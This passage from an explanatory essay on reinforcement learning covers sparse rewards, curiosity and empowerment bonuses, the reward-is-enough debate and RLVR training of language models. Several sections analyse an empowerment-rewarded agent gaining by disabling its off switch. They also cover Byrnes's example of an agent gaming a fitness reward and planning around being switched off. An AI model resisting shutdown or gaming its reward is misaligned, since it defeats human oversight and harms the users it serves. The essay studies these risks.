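Another remedy gets more out of failures. In 2017 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI published hindsight experience replay, which works for tasks where the agent can be told which goal to aim for. The steps are:

1. The policy receives a goal along with its observation, for example "push the block to point A".
2. The agent tries, fails, and leaves the block at point B.
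3. The algorithm stores the attempt as a failure to reach A.
4. It also stores a second copy with the goal changed to B, under which the same actions count as a success.
5. The network trains on both copies and gradually learns how to reach whatever goal it receives.

In a puzzle used to illustrate relabelling, the agent sees a row of n bits and has to turn it into a target row by flipping one bit at a time. It gets no credit until every bit matches. DQN alone solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits. With relabelling, it solved the puzzle with 50 bits, which has about 10¹⁵ possible rows. Relabelling also taught a simulated robot arm to push, slide and pick up objects from a sparse reward, tasks on which the same algorithm had failed without it.

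Relabelling teaches an agent how to reach places, but not which place is worth reaching. In the building, every walk is a successful example of how to reach some room, so after enough walks an agent could learn to reach any room by its number. If nobody told it which room had the reward, it would still have to try them one by one.

Even so, the algorithm can produce a less narrow agent from a simple objective. The reward for each attempt is still a single pass or fail, but the agent learns a skill that serves many goals because it was trained on many goals.

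### Rewarding curiosity

Novelty bonuses are a form of intrinsic motivation, in which the agent generates its own reward. One common version rewards surprise. A second network predicts what the agent will observe next, and the reward is the information in the actual observation, −log(p), where p is the probability the network gave that observation.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested how far this reward alone would take an agent. They trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without ever showing the agents the score. Agents using the best screen representation outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. One agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros., found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that the game emulator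 malfunctioned.

These scores partly reflect how people design games. Games usually reward players for getting somewhere new, so an agent that seeks new places will collect points without trying to. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, exploring had little to do with scoring, and a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

The agents also learned to stay alive without any reward for it. Burda and colleagues had removed the signal that marks the end of a game, since a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to score well at Breakout. Without that signal, dying just returned the agent to the opening screen, which it had seen many times and could predict well, so it got little reward there. Staying alive in Breakout kept the half-demolished wall of bricks on the screen, with its increasingly complicated pattern.

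This is a small version of the argument about survival as a means, and it depends on what happens after the agent dies. In Pitfall!, losing a life moves the explorer to the left edge of the screen, and the search in *TopoExplore* (2026) can use death as a shortcut. Curiosity may also lead an agent to seek danger. Once the agent trained with random network distillation had collected all the points it could reliably get, it spent its time jumping back and forth over a moving skull and slipping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that it did so because such moments are hard to reach and so remain rare in its experience.

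The best-known failure of surprise as a reward is the noisy television. A screen showing random static is impossible to predict, so an agent rewarded for surprise can watch it forever and learn nothing. The curiosity study tested this thought experiment in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the far end. Before the television was added, an agent without curiosity never found the goal, while a curious agent usually learned to reach it every time. With a television in the maze and an action that switched it to a random channel, curious agents learned far more slowly, although some still reached the goal after much longer training.

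A similar thing happened in Montezuma's Revenge without a television. To stop agents from memorising a fixed list of moves, researchers often make the game repeat the previous action at random. An agent with a surprise bonus kept walking back and forth across the boundary between two rooms because it could not predict whether its next step would carry it over, and it scored 400 points.

One fix is to reward improvement in the agent's predictions instead of the size of its errors. Static never becomes more predictable, so the agent no longer gets a reward for watching it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) uses a reward of this kind, and its agent began scoring on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while random network distillation took 50 million.

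### Rewarding control

Empowerment is a reward for being able to influence things. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues defined it in 2005 using mutual information, which measures how many bits one quantity reveals about another. An agent's empowerment in situation s is

E(s) = max I(A; O′ | s),

where A is a sequence of the agent's next few actions and O′ is what it observes afterwards. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If the environment contains no randomness, this is just the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes that the agent can bring about. An agent that can produce eight outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment, and one that is locked in a box has none. Random static adds nothing, since the agent's actions don't affect it.

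An agent at the entrance of the building can steer itself to any of 1,048,576 rooms, so it has 20 bits of empowerment. Each turn halves the number of rooms it can still reach, which removes one bit. Inside a room, where the episode ends, it has none. If empowerment were its only reward and it could stand still, it would stay at the entrance, where its empowerment is highest, and never look for the reward that the designers put in the building.

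The off switch also lowers the agent's empowerment. Suppose somebody presses it half the time, before the agent can set out. The agent's choice of route then makes a difference only half the time, and its empowerment at the entrance falls from 20 bits to 10. Disabling the switch would restore the other 10, so an agent rewarded for empowerment would gain directly from disabling it, even if it had no use for the rooms.

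### The optimal reward problem

Training an agent on surprise or control can be the right choice even when the designer cares about something else. In 2010, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg explained why by separating the designer's objective from the reward that the agent learns from. The optimal reward problem is to find the training reward that leads the agent to do best by the designer's objective, averaged over the environments it might face.

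For a learner with unlimited experience and computing power, the designer's own objective is an optimal reward. Real learners have a limited lifetime, plan only a few steps ahead or can't observe everything, and a different reward can help make up for those limits. Random network distillation, for example, adds a novelty bonus to a game's score. An agent trained on both scored more than three times as high in the game as one trained on the score alone.

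Singh, Lewis and Barto had already run an experiment in 2009 in which a simulated animal lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 1 in 10 chance of becoming thirsty again. The researchers tried many reward functions, each giving different values to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. For each one, they let animals learn from scratch and scored them only on how much of their lives they spent not hungry.

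The best reward functions penalised thirst. The designers valued water only as a means to eating. An animal with unlimited time would have learned that drinking helped it eat, but one with a single short lifetime did better if thirst was unpleasant in itself. Singh and his colleagues compared this to evolution, which selects for leaving descendants but has produced animals that feel hunger, thirst and curiosity.

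### When the means becomes the reward

In the power-seeking prediction, power is a means to other goals. The thirst experiment shows how a means can become part of the reward. A designer who wants a slow learner to eat well has a reason to reward drinking if drinking helps with eating. Similarly, if control over its surroundings helps an agent with most tasks, a designer who wants a slow learner to do well at them has a reason to reward control, and empowerment is an existing way to do that.

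Slow learning is therefore poor reassurance about power-seeking, because designers want to speed learning up, and some methods for doing so directly reward the agent for gaining power.

An agent that wants power only as a means has reasons to stop seeking it. In the building, disabling the off switch is worthwhile only if the agent expects to gain more from the one reward than it loses by disabling the switch. Once it has collected that reward, the switch no longer matters. If the agent is rewarded for control itself, the task sets no such limit. All this assumes that the agent comes to pursue what its training rewards, which it may not.

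Novelty bonuses are less worrying than empowerment in one respect, because they fade as places become familiar. Empowerment doesn't fade this way, since it depends on what the agent can do from where it is. A novelty bonus proportional to 1/√N falls to a tenth of its first value after 100 visits and to a hundredth after 10,000. Ecoffet and colleagues describe intrinsic reward as a consumable resource. In a small game, the agent eventually uses it up, leaving only the task reward, but in a large world, fading gives the agent a reason to move on to places it hasn't seen. Some newer bonuses, including both in the invisible-path experiment, also start counting novelty again in each episode.

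A better reply is that novelty can guide the search without becoming part of the agent's reward. In Go-Explore and in Mhammedi and Cohan's 2026 method, a preference for unfamiliar positions determines where the search goes next. The network that plays the game then learns from the resulting sequences, and in the 2026 method it trains only on the game's original rewards. On Montezuma's Revenge, this approach beats agents with novelty bonuses by a wide margin, so designers who can reload their environment don't have to choose between good exploration and an agent with a simple reward. If they can't reload it, the agent has to explore for itself, and a novelty bonus is still the usual way to make it do so.

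Other researchers propose keeping empowerment as a reward but applying it to the user, so that an assistant is rewarded for increasing the user's control over the world instead of its own. This responds to a problem that already exists in a mild form. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, found patterns that could leave users less in control of their own lives. It warns that training for short-term satisfaction may encourage these patterns.

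Empowering one person can disempower another, however. An assistant that moves a heavy box out of its user's way may block someone else's path with it. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that helped one user while a bystander shared the space. The bystander lost power in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated grid worlds, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities.

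*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective that combines the power of everyone affected, now and in the future, and gives weight to how fairly that power is spread. It departs from the 2005 definition of empowerment, which leaves out what people want and how well they can plan. Under that definition, a person facing 10,000 unlabelled buttons, each with a different effect, would have about 13 bits of empowerment, while a person with three buttons they understood would have fewer than 2.

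## Whether one reward can produce broad ability

David Silver led the work on DeepMind's Go programs, which Ord cites as examples of narrowness. In 2021 Silver and three co-authors drew nearly the opposite lesson from them in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Their reward-is-enough hypothesis is that one can explain intelligence, and every ability that goes with it, as a means of gaining more reward. On this view, an agent that was good at maximising one number would develop perception, language, social skill and the rest if it were in a rich enough environment.

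### Squirrels, kitchens and pebbles

On this account, a squirrel maximises something like the absence of hunger. To do that well, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them on branches and in loose soil, choose hiding places, remember them, and mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to recognise a fork under grease or glare, follow conversation well enough to predict the next mess, and persuade small children to make less mess. The agent needs these abilities because its surroundings are complicated, even though none of them is rewarded separately.

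If the breadth comes from the environment, the choice of reward should hardly matter, and Silver and colleagues accept this. A squirrel that maximised its survival time or minimised its pain would need much the same skills. Their most extreme example is an agent that gets 1 point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, invent new technology and build a corporation.

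According to the hypothesis, an agent rewarded only for collecting pebbles would learn to speak if speaking brought in more pebbles. This is a much stronger claim than saying that rewards can teach an agent things, as when a designer teaches it to speak by rewarding each correct sentence.

The same reasoning implies that a poor environment produces a narrow agent. The building with 20 junctions contains only corridors and rooms, so the best possible policy there is a list of 20 turns, and more training wouldn't improve it. In a city with locked doors and passers-by who knew the way, an agent looking for the same room would do better if it could ask for directions.

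The pebble story describes the best policy, but a learner may end up with a much worse one. An agent that has learned to pick up pebbles on one beach earns a steady reward. Founding a company would take it away from the beach for months, and a partly built company would earn it no reward. Trial and error reinforces whatever has already worked, so the agent could easily keep picking up pebbles on the same beach.

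Silver and colleagues give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they concede that one can construct environments in which learning fails. They also write that, over long or infinite streams of experience, "without intermediate feedback, learning is not possible". A squirrel, for example, gets such feedback every time it eats. Their hypothesis is about rewards that are simple to describe, and it doesn't support the idea that a single pass or fail at the end of a long life could teach an agent much. They answer the worry that a reward carries too little information by arguing that a good agent also learns from everything else it observes, for instance by predicting what it will see next.

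### Circularity, birdsong and trade-offs

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and measure success by reward, so an agent that maximises reward is intelligent by definition. Roitblat compares this to a Molière character's explanation that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

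That complaint about the general statement is fair, but the examples go beyond the definition. The definition doesn't mention language, so it would be a real discovery if a robot rewarded only for a clean kitchen learned to talk. It is much harder to see what would count against the hypothesis, because if the robot never spoke, a defender could always reply that the kitchen was too simple or the learning algorithm too weak.

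Roitblat also argues that rewards can only select among behaviours that an agent already produces. A mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar. AlphaZero's designers supplied the rules, a way of representing the board, a method of searching possible moves, and the setup for playing against itself. All of that is true, but a fixed list of elementary actions can still combine into behaviour that nobody listed. AlphaZero could only place stones on a board, and it found opening sequences that were new to human players. An agent may never find a useful combination, which is the exploration problem again.

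Steven Byrnes, in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), objects that brains use more than one training signal and have good reason to. A young songbird, for example, has to learn to sing and also decide how long to practise. The part of its brain that controls the song should get more reward when the song sounds better, but the part that allocates its time should get more reward for practising when the song sounds worse, because a bad singer needs the practice. Birds solve this by sending different signals to the two areas.

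Perception raises a similar difficulty. Byrnes imagines a camper who hears scuttling at night, looks up and sees a huge spider coming at him. If his whole brain learned to make bad experiences less likely, he might become less willing to camp there, which is sensible. But he would also become less likely to open his eyes at such a sound, and his visual system would become less likely to classify the next spider as a spider. A perceptual system needs to learn from whether its predictions were accurate, regardless of whether what it perceives is good or bad.

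Silver and colleagues could accept nearly all of this, since they allow an agent to learn from predictions and even have an internal reward that differs from the designer's. Byrnes anticipates this reply and accepts it, but says it makes the claim much milder than the paper's title suggests. One reward would then be enough for a system that also learns from several other things.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues, in *Scalar reward is not enough*, agree that a single-number reward could produce knowledge, imitation and a basic form of language. They doubt that it would produce abilities that depend on balancing several aims, such as persuading someone without losing their trust. Part of their case is mathematical. Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes:

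| Route | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

If the reward is w × speed + (1 − w) × safety, with w anywhere between 0 and 1, route C always scores 4 and the better of the other two scores at least 5. So no weighting makes C the best route, even though many owners would prefer a delivery that is neither reckless nor very slow.

The reward could instead be the lower of the two scores, which is 4 for route C and 0 for the others. But speed and safety build up over the whole trip, so whoever computes this reward has to keep a running record of both. A single number can therefore express the owner's preference only if it depends on more than the present moment.

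Vamplew and colleagues also point out that the pebble collector closely resembles Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. Silver and colleagues present the collector's ability to persuade people, develop technology and build organisations as good news about intelligence, but the same abilities would make an agent with a trivial goal dangerous. Evidence for the reward-is-enough hypothesis therefore weakens the case for thinking an agent is safe because its reward is simple.

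### Goals that no reward can express

Richard Sutton, one of Silver's co-authors, had earlier proposed the reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single-number reward. It is about which goals can be written as rewards, whereas the reward-is-enough hypothesis is about the abilities that result from pursuing one. Researchers have largely settled the older claim, and whether it holds depends on how much the reward can take into account.

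Suppose a security robot passes an east door and then a west door every night, and its owner wants exactly one of them locked but doesn't care which. The robot's reward is e for locking the east door, w for locking the west door, and 0 for leaving a door open. Locking only the west door must earn more than locking neither, so w must be greater than 0. But locking only the east door must earn more than locking both, so e must be greater than e + w, which means w must be less than 0. No values of e and w satisfy both conditions.

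Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. A Markov reward depends only on the current situation and action, not on what happened earlier. One task it cannot express is that an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They also found an efficient method to decide whether a Markov reward can express a given task in a given environment, and tried it on random tasks in tiny environments, most with four situations and three actions. Under nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable reward.

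The security robot's problem disappears if the robot remembers what it did at the east door. Being at the west door with the east door locked then counts as a different situation from being there with the east door open, so the reward can differ between them.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. Four of their five conditions are the standard ones for rational preferences:

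- The goal ranks every pair of outcomes, if only as equally good.
- The ranking never goes round in a circle.
- Mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better.
- For any good, middling and bad outcome, some gamble between the good one and the bad one is exactly as attractive as the middling one.

The new condition concerns time. If the value of a history h is u(h), then adding an experience t to the front of it must give

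u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for that experience and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. A shared beginning can therefore shrink the difference between two continuations, but it can't reverse which one is better. The security robot's owner breaks this condition, because locking the west door is an improvement after one beginning and a mistake after the other.

Limits on risk can break the third condition. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest service that keeps expected accidents below some ceiling. It rejects a fast plan that exceeds the ceiling and chooses a slow one that doesn't. Now suppose a coin toss decides each day whether the company uses its chosen plan or a third, very safe one. Expected accidents may then fall below the ceiling even with the fast plan, in which case the company prefers the fast plan to the slow one.

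More expressive rewards are available. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), a reward made up of a list of numbers can always pick out a given set of fixed policies. Bowling and colleagues note that a single number is enough for any goal that meets the four standard conditions, if the reward is computed from the entire history. In practice, few designers could compute such a reward, and few agents could learn from it.

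These theorems limit designers more than agents. The reward-is-enough hypothesis requires only that some simple reward lead to broad ability, so it can hold even if that reward, such as a squirrel's hunger, can't express every possible goal. A designer who wants one particular behaviour has a harder problem, because there may be no reward that expresses it. Abel and colleagues even found tasks that a reward can express in each of several environments separately, but that no single reward can express in all of them.

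The most recent paper in this line of work, Abel and Ho's *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), treats rewards as a language for describing goals. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank behaviour the same way. Abel and Ho also separate what a reward can express from how easy it is to compute with, and most interest in Markov rewards has come from the second. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) holds that even computing with rewards works poorly at scale. According to the paper, there is no known way to break a sparse-reward problem as large as the video game Zelda into reward-maximising parts, and it calls the reward hypothesis a barrier to progress on such problems.

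### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) write that reinforcement learning mastered board games, video games and a few physical tasks, but never progressed from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. Language models trained on human writing then acquired a far wider range of skills. Silver and Sutton call the earlier successes "more narrow" by comparison. They think the language models' approach is limited too, because an agent that learns from human judgements can't discover ideas that its judges fail to appreciate. They expect the next generation of agents to act over months or years and to learn mostly from measurable consequences, such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels or profits.

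One of their examples is AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for formal mathematics. It generated 100 million proofs by reinforcement learning with a proof checker, but it started with about 100,000 that mathematicians had written over many years.

Silver and Sutton repeat the argument that a single reward may be enough for broad ability. They add that people will want agents that pursue whatever goal a user has, and they propose a neural network that turns the user's request into a reward. If someone asked to get fitter, the agent might maximise some function of the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and the network would adjust the function if the user became unhappy. People could correct a paperclip-making agent in the same way, before it used up the Earth's resources. This kind of reward is simple only in that it is a single number.

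Byrnes, in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), agrees that such agents could become extremely capable but disputes that the proposal would keep them under control. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could attach the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching the agent off. Developers currently deal with such behavior by stopping the agent, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes argues that an agent good enough at planning would foresee the interruption and plan around it.

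Silver and Sutton acknowledge that nothing guarantees perfect alignment, and that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. They also expect the physical world to slow progress, since drug trials, for example, take time. Neither side of this exchange argues that agents with long, rich experience will develop slowly and stay narrow. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, whose first funding round was around a billion dollars, according to a March 2026 blog post, *Era of Experience*.

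### Where the missing information came from

If a win or a loss provides at most about one bit, successful agents must have got the rest of what they needed from somewhere else. AlphaZero is the clearest case. Its network looks at a position and produces a probability p for each legal move and an estimate v of the final result. Before each move, a search runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by p and v, and produces a better set of probabilities, π. When the game ends with result z, training adjusts the network at every position to reduce

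(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a),

along with a small penalty on large parameters. The first term teaches the network to predict who will win. The second teaches it to guess immediately what the search took 800 simulations to find. With a better network the next search goes further, and the network then learns from that search. A game of 200 moves gives the network 200 positions to learn from, each with a target for every legal move, even though the reward arrives once.

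In self-play, the opponent is always about as strong as the agent, so the result of each game stays informative. A beginner who only played champions would lose every game and learn almost nothing from the score.

Even so, AlphaZero needed 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 140 million of Go, according to DeepMind's 2018 paper in *Science*. At one bit per game, the Go results come to 17.5 megabytes.

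In a sense, AlphaZero needed no information from those games. The rules of Go determine the best moves in every position, so a computer with unlimited power could work out perfect play without playing any games. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, and it used games and searches to work out their consequences. The bit count leaves out computation, which was the only limit in Go. There is no short, complete set of rules for a company or a chemistry laboratory.

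MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, had no access to the rules during its search. It learned a model of how its moves would affect future rewards and results, and searched with that instead. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and the same algorithm set records on Atari games. This answers part of Roitblat's complaint about built-in knowledge, though MuZero's designers still chose the search method and the format of its observations.

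When agents compete, one side's solution can become the other side's next problem, so even a bare environment can become difficult without a designer adding new problems. In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. At each step the hiders received 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the reverse. The agents received no reward for touching the objects. Over hundreds of millions of games the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers then learned to climb over the walls with ramps, so the hiders learned to lock the ramps away first. Later the seekers found a quirk in the simulation that let them ride on top of a box, and the hiders began locking all the boxes too.

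Baker and colleagues then retrained the agents on five new tasks, including counting objects and building to a plan. Agents with hide-and-seek experience did modestly better on three of the five than agents that started from scratch or had been trained on curiosity. The hide-and-seek reward had produced some skills that were useful outside the game, but their transfer to new tasks was limited.

DeepMind got wider transfer in 2021 by generating the tasks themselves. Its XLand agents trained in simulated worlds with varying landscapes, objects and opponents, and each agent could see a description of its current goal, such as being near a purple cube. The reward was a single number recording whether the goal held at that moment. Although the reward was this simple, agents in the final generation experienced about 3.4 million different tasks over 200 billion steps. They earned some reward on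 almost every test task, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that they had not seen in training. When an agent had no working strategy for a task, it often moved objects around until it reached a rewarding arrangement.

A third source is the agent's own observations. DreamerV3, published by Danijar Hafner and colleagues in 2023, learns a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get after a given action. The agent then trains its policy on sequences generated by this model, so it gets a lot of practice from each stretch of real experience. In the video game Minecraft, it received 1 point for each of 12 milestones, from collecting a log to obtaining a diamond. It was the first program to find diamonds there without human examples or a hand-made sequence of easier tasks.

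Hafner and colleagues also found that performance fell much further when they stopped the model from learning to reconstruct its observations than when they stopped it from learning its internal representation from rewards. Most of what the model needed came from watching the game, as one would expect from the framework of Lu and colleagues. The agent relied on rewards mainly to learn which parts of that knowledge to use.

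Ord's examples, however, were specialists. The Go network couldn't play chess, since DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and DreamerV3 also starts from scratch on each of its more than 150 tasks. In these cases, a general algorithm produced narrow agents. This is weak evidence against the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which predicts a narrow agent wherever the environment requires only narrow skills. But it supports the more limited claim that a strong reward and a lot of practice won't by themselves make an agent broad.

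The interference between Atari games is better evidence for Ord, because that training did include varied tasks. But part of the interference arose because some games award thousands of points and others only a few, so the high-scoring games dominated training. In 2018 another DeepMind team rescaled the rewards automatically and trained one network on 57 Atari games, and its median score was above human level. That still falls far short of showing that the network could play an unfamiliar game well.

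### Evolution, slow and broad

Evolution is the largest example of broad ability from a simple criterion. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and it has produced echolocation, nest-building and human language. It has done this with very little information per generation. David MacKay, a physicist at Cambridge, estimated in a 2003 textbook how fast a population can acquire information about what makes its members fit. In his simplified model, the fitter half of each generation survives. An asexual species then gains at most about one bit per generation, while a sexual species can gain on the order of √G bits, where G is the size of the genome in bits. For a genome of 100 million bits, that is about 10,000 bits per generation, which is still little information from the lives of an entire population.

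Evolution was slow, taking close to four billion years to produce a species that could write. In a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all nervous systems over evolutionary history performed around 10⁴¹ operations. That is more than 10¹⁴ times as many as the largest AI training runs of 2025 used. Evolution therefore supports the prediction that simple objectives produce agents slowly, but it counts against the prediction that those agents will be narrow, because information that arrives slowly can still add up to broad ability.

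Byrnes objects that the comparison mixes two kinds of learning. Evolution changes the design of brains over generations, and each brain learns during its own life. The reward-is-enough hypothesis is trivially true of evolution, which did produce intelligence, but mostly false of learning within an animal's lifetime. Animals are born with a great deal of structure and also learn from prediction and from several separate signals. Few developers have the resources to repeat evolution, so the lifetime version of the hypothesis matters more for AI.

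Animals also don't pursue the criterion that shaped them. Vamplew and colleagues describe organisms as bundles of drives for food, water, company, sex and much else. Even for salt, an animal has taste receptors, signals from digestion and detectors of the concentration of its blood. Perhaps the breadth of animal abilities depends on this variety of drives. A defender of the single-reward view can answer that one criterion produced all the drives, and the 2009 thirst experiment showed on a small scale how that can happen. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an artificial agent might develop its own drives too, but they think it more practical for designers to build in several objectives than to wait for an agent to develop them.

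*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) disputes that maximising is the right description of animal drives or evolution. Blood sugar and body temperature can be lethal when too high or too low, so a drive works more like a minimum standard than a score to maximise. A thirsty animal drinks until it has had enough. On this view, replication has no best possible value either, and evolution is open-ended. An agent trained to maximise a reward without limit could therefore lack the stopping point that animals have, which matters for power-seeking.

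Citing humans as evidence also overlooks the species that never developed general intelligence. Bacteria have been selected for reproductive success for as long as our ancestors have, and bacteria are still single-celled. Most lineages became very good at a way of life that didn't require general intelligence, much as an agent can settle on a narrow strategy that earns it reward. Humans show that a simple criterion can lead to broad ability, but one success among millions of species is weak evidence of how often it will.

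### Could a simple goal grow a capable mind?

The power-seeking prediction usually begins with an agent that is already highly capable and has a simple goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that such an agent is possible, but not that any learning process would produce one. Several objections start from that point.

Stuart Armstrong, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defended a careful version of the orthogonality thesis in 2013. He excluded goals too complicated for the agent to hold and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be stupid. Neither exclusion covers the goal of making paperclips. Armstrong argued that anyone who denies the thesis for some goal must accept, oddly, that even a rich and determined society would be bound to fail if it tried to build an efficient agent with that goal. This is a strong argument about what skilled designers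 could build on purpose, but a much weaker one about what a learner would become if it started out ignorant with only the goal to guide it.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a 2023 blog post that an agent able to take on any goal would need a lot of computing, because it would have to plan for each new goal from scratch. Practical agents need less because they store what they have learned about the goals they pursue. AlphaZero's network, for example, can estimate who is likely to win a game of Go without searching ahead. If AlphaZero had to arrange its stones in a circle instead, those estimates would be nearly useless, and it would have to rely on search alone. Millidge concludes that goals and abilities will be mixed together in real agents, so an agent given a new goal will usually lose some of its ability.

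How much an agent must learn to pursue a new goal, however, depends on what it already knows. An estimate of who is winning is tied to one goal, while a prediction of what will happen next is useful for many. DreamerV3's world model learns mostly to make such predictions, as does a language model in pretraining. An agent with a good enough model of the world could learn to pursue a silly goal with fairly little extra training.

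Another objection is that selection would tend to make the most capable agents ones with wide interests. An agent that cared only about paperclips from the start would have no interest in most of what it came across, and would learn slowly. Agents that found learning rewarding in itself would overtake it, so a brilliant mind with a single trivial aim would rarely develop.

The standard reply, that an agent can be curious as a means, works only for an agent that can already see what knowledge is good for. A paperclip maker that understands how much metallurgy would help has every reason to study it, but a beginner can't know that a subject will be useful before learning anything about it. The simulated animals in the thirst experiment were in that position, and they did better when water was rewarding for its own sake.

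A learner that starts from nothing probably needs more than one simple goal. But curiosity doesn't replace other goals, and an agent that wanted both knowledge and paperclips would have at least as much use for resources as one that wanted only paperclips. The curiosity can also be temporary. In Mhammedi and Cohan's method, it guided only the search, and the final network never learned from it.

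## Pass-or-fail rewards for pretrained language models

Pretraining teaches a language model to write plausible solutions to many problems, some of them correct, before developers give it a pass-or-fail reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, partly attributes the success of the company's reinforcement learning to pretraining on a lot of mathematics and code, which enabled the model to produce good candidate solutions for the training to pick out and strengthen.

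Researchers broadly agree on this, but they disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

### One step of training

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a maths problem and two of them are right. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with an average of 0.25. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), turns each reward into a score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation, which here is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433:

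right answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73

wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The update raises the probability of every token in the two right answers and lowers that of every token in the six wrong ones, in proportion to these scores.

A toy model with one adjustable number, z, shows the effect. It uses a correct method with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and a faulty method otherwise, and p starts at 0.25. A small increase in z raises the logarithm of the correct method's probability by 0.75 times that increase, and lowers the logarithm of the faulty method's by 0.25 times. The average update over the eight answers is therefore

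[2 × 1.73 × 0.75 + 6 × (−0.58) × (−0.25)] / 8 ≈ 0.43.

If z rises by that amount, p goes from 25% to 34%. If every later group contained its expected share of right answers, eight such steps would bring p to about 91%. Training a real model spreads the change over billions of parameters and uses much smaller steps.

The grader supplied eight results, worth at most one bit each. So little feedback can have a large effect because the update reinforces whole solutions that the model wrote itself.

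If all eight answers are wrong, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing, even if one answer went wrong only in its last line. The model also learns nothing if all eight are right. At a pass rate of 25%, all eight answers fail about 10% of the time. At a pass rate of 1%, they all fail 92% of the time, and at 0.1%, more than 99% of the time.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes two runs that fit this picture. A model that began by succeeding on about 30% of its training attempts gained 12 points on a test of school maths problems within 140 steps. Another model, which already succeeded on about 77% of its attempts, gained nothing measurable, and in many of its groups all or nearly all attempts got the same reward. The runs also used different problems and starting models, so the pass rate may not fully explain the difference in gains.

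Whether the update is zero depends on how the algorithm scores answers. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give each wrong answer a fixed reward of −1 and don't subtract the group's average, so eight wrong answers all become less likely. This gives the model some signal about what to avoid, but none about what to write instead.

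### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero to test how much a pretrained model could improve from a simple reward, without worked solutions to imitate. It started with a base model that had been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens and had no other training. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in fields such as mathematics, programming and logic. DeepSeek rewarded it for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

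Over 10,400 steps, the model's first-try accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised this to 86.7%. The model's answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, although the reward didn't directly measure either. Part of the improvement in accuracy was a jump at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length.

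R1-Zero was uneven outside these fields. It scored 75.8% on graduate-level science questions but only 46.6% on a test of following instructions precisely and 12.2% on a test of editing code in several programming languages. DeepSeek's finished model, R1, which also learned from written examples and from rewards based on human preferences, scored 83.3% on the instruction test and 53.3% on the code-editing test, though slightly less than R1-Zero on the science questions. R1-Zero looks like an example of the narrowness that Ord predicted. But *DeepSeek-R1* compares it on these tests only with later versions, not with its base model, so we can't tell from these scores whether reinforcement learning weakened its other skills or just left them undeveloped.

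### Better odds or new abilities

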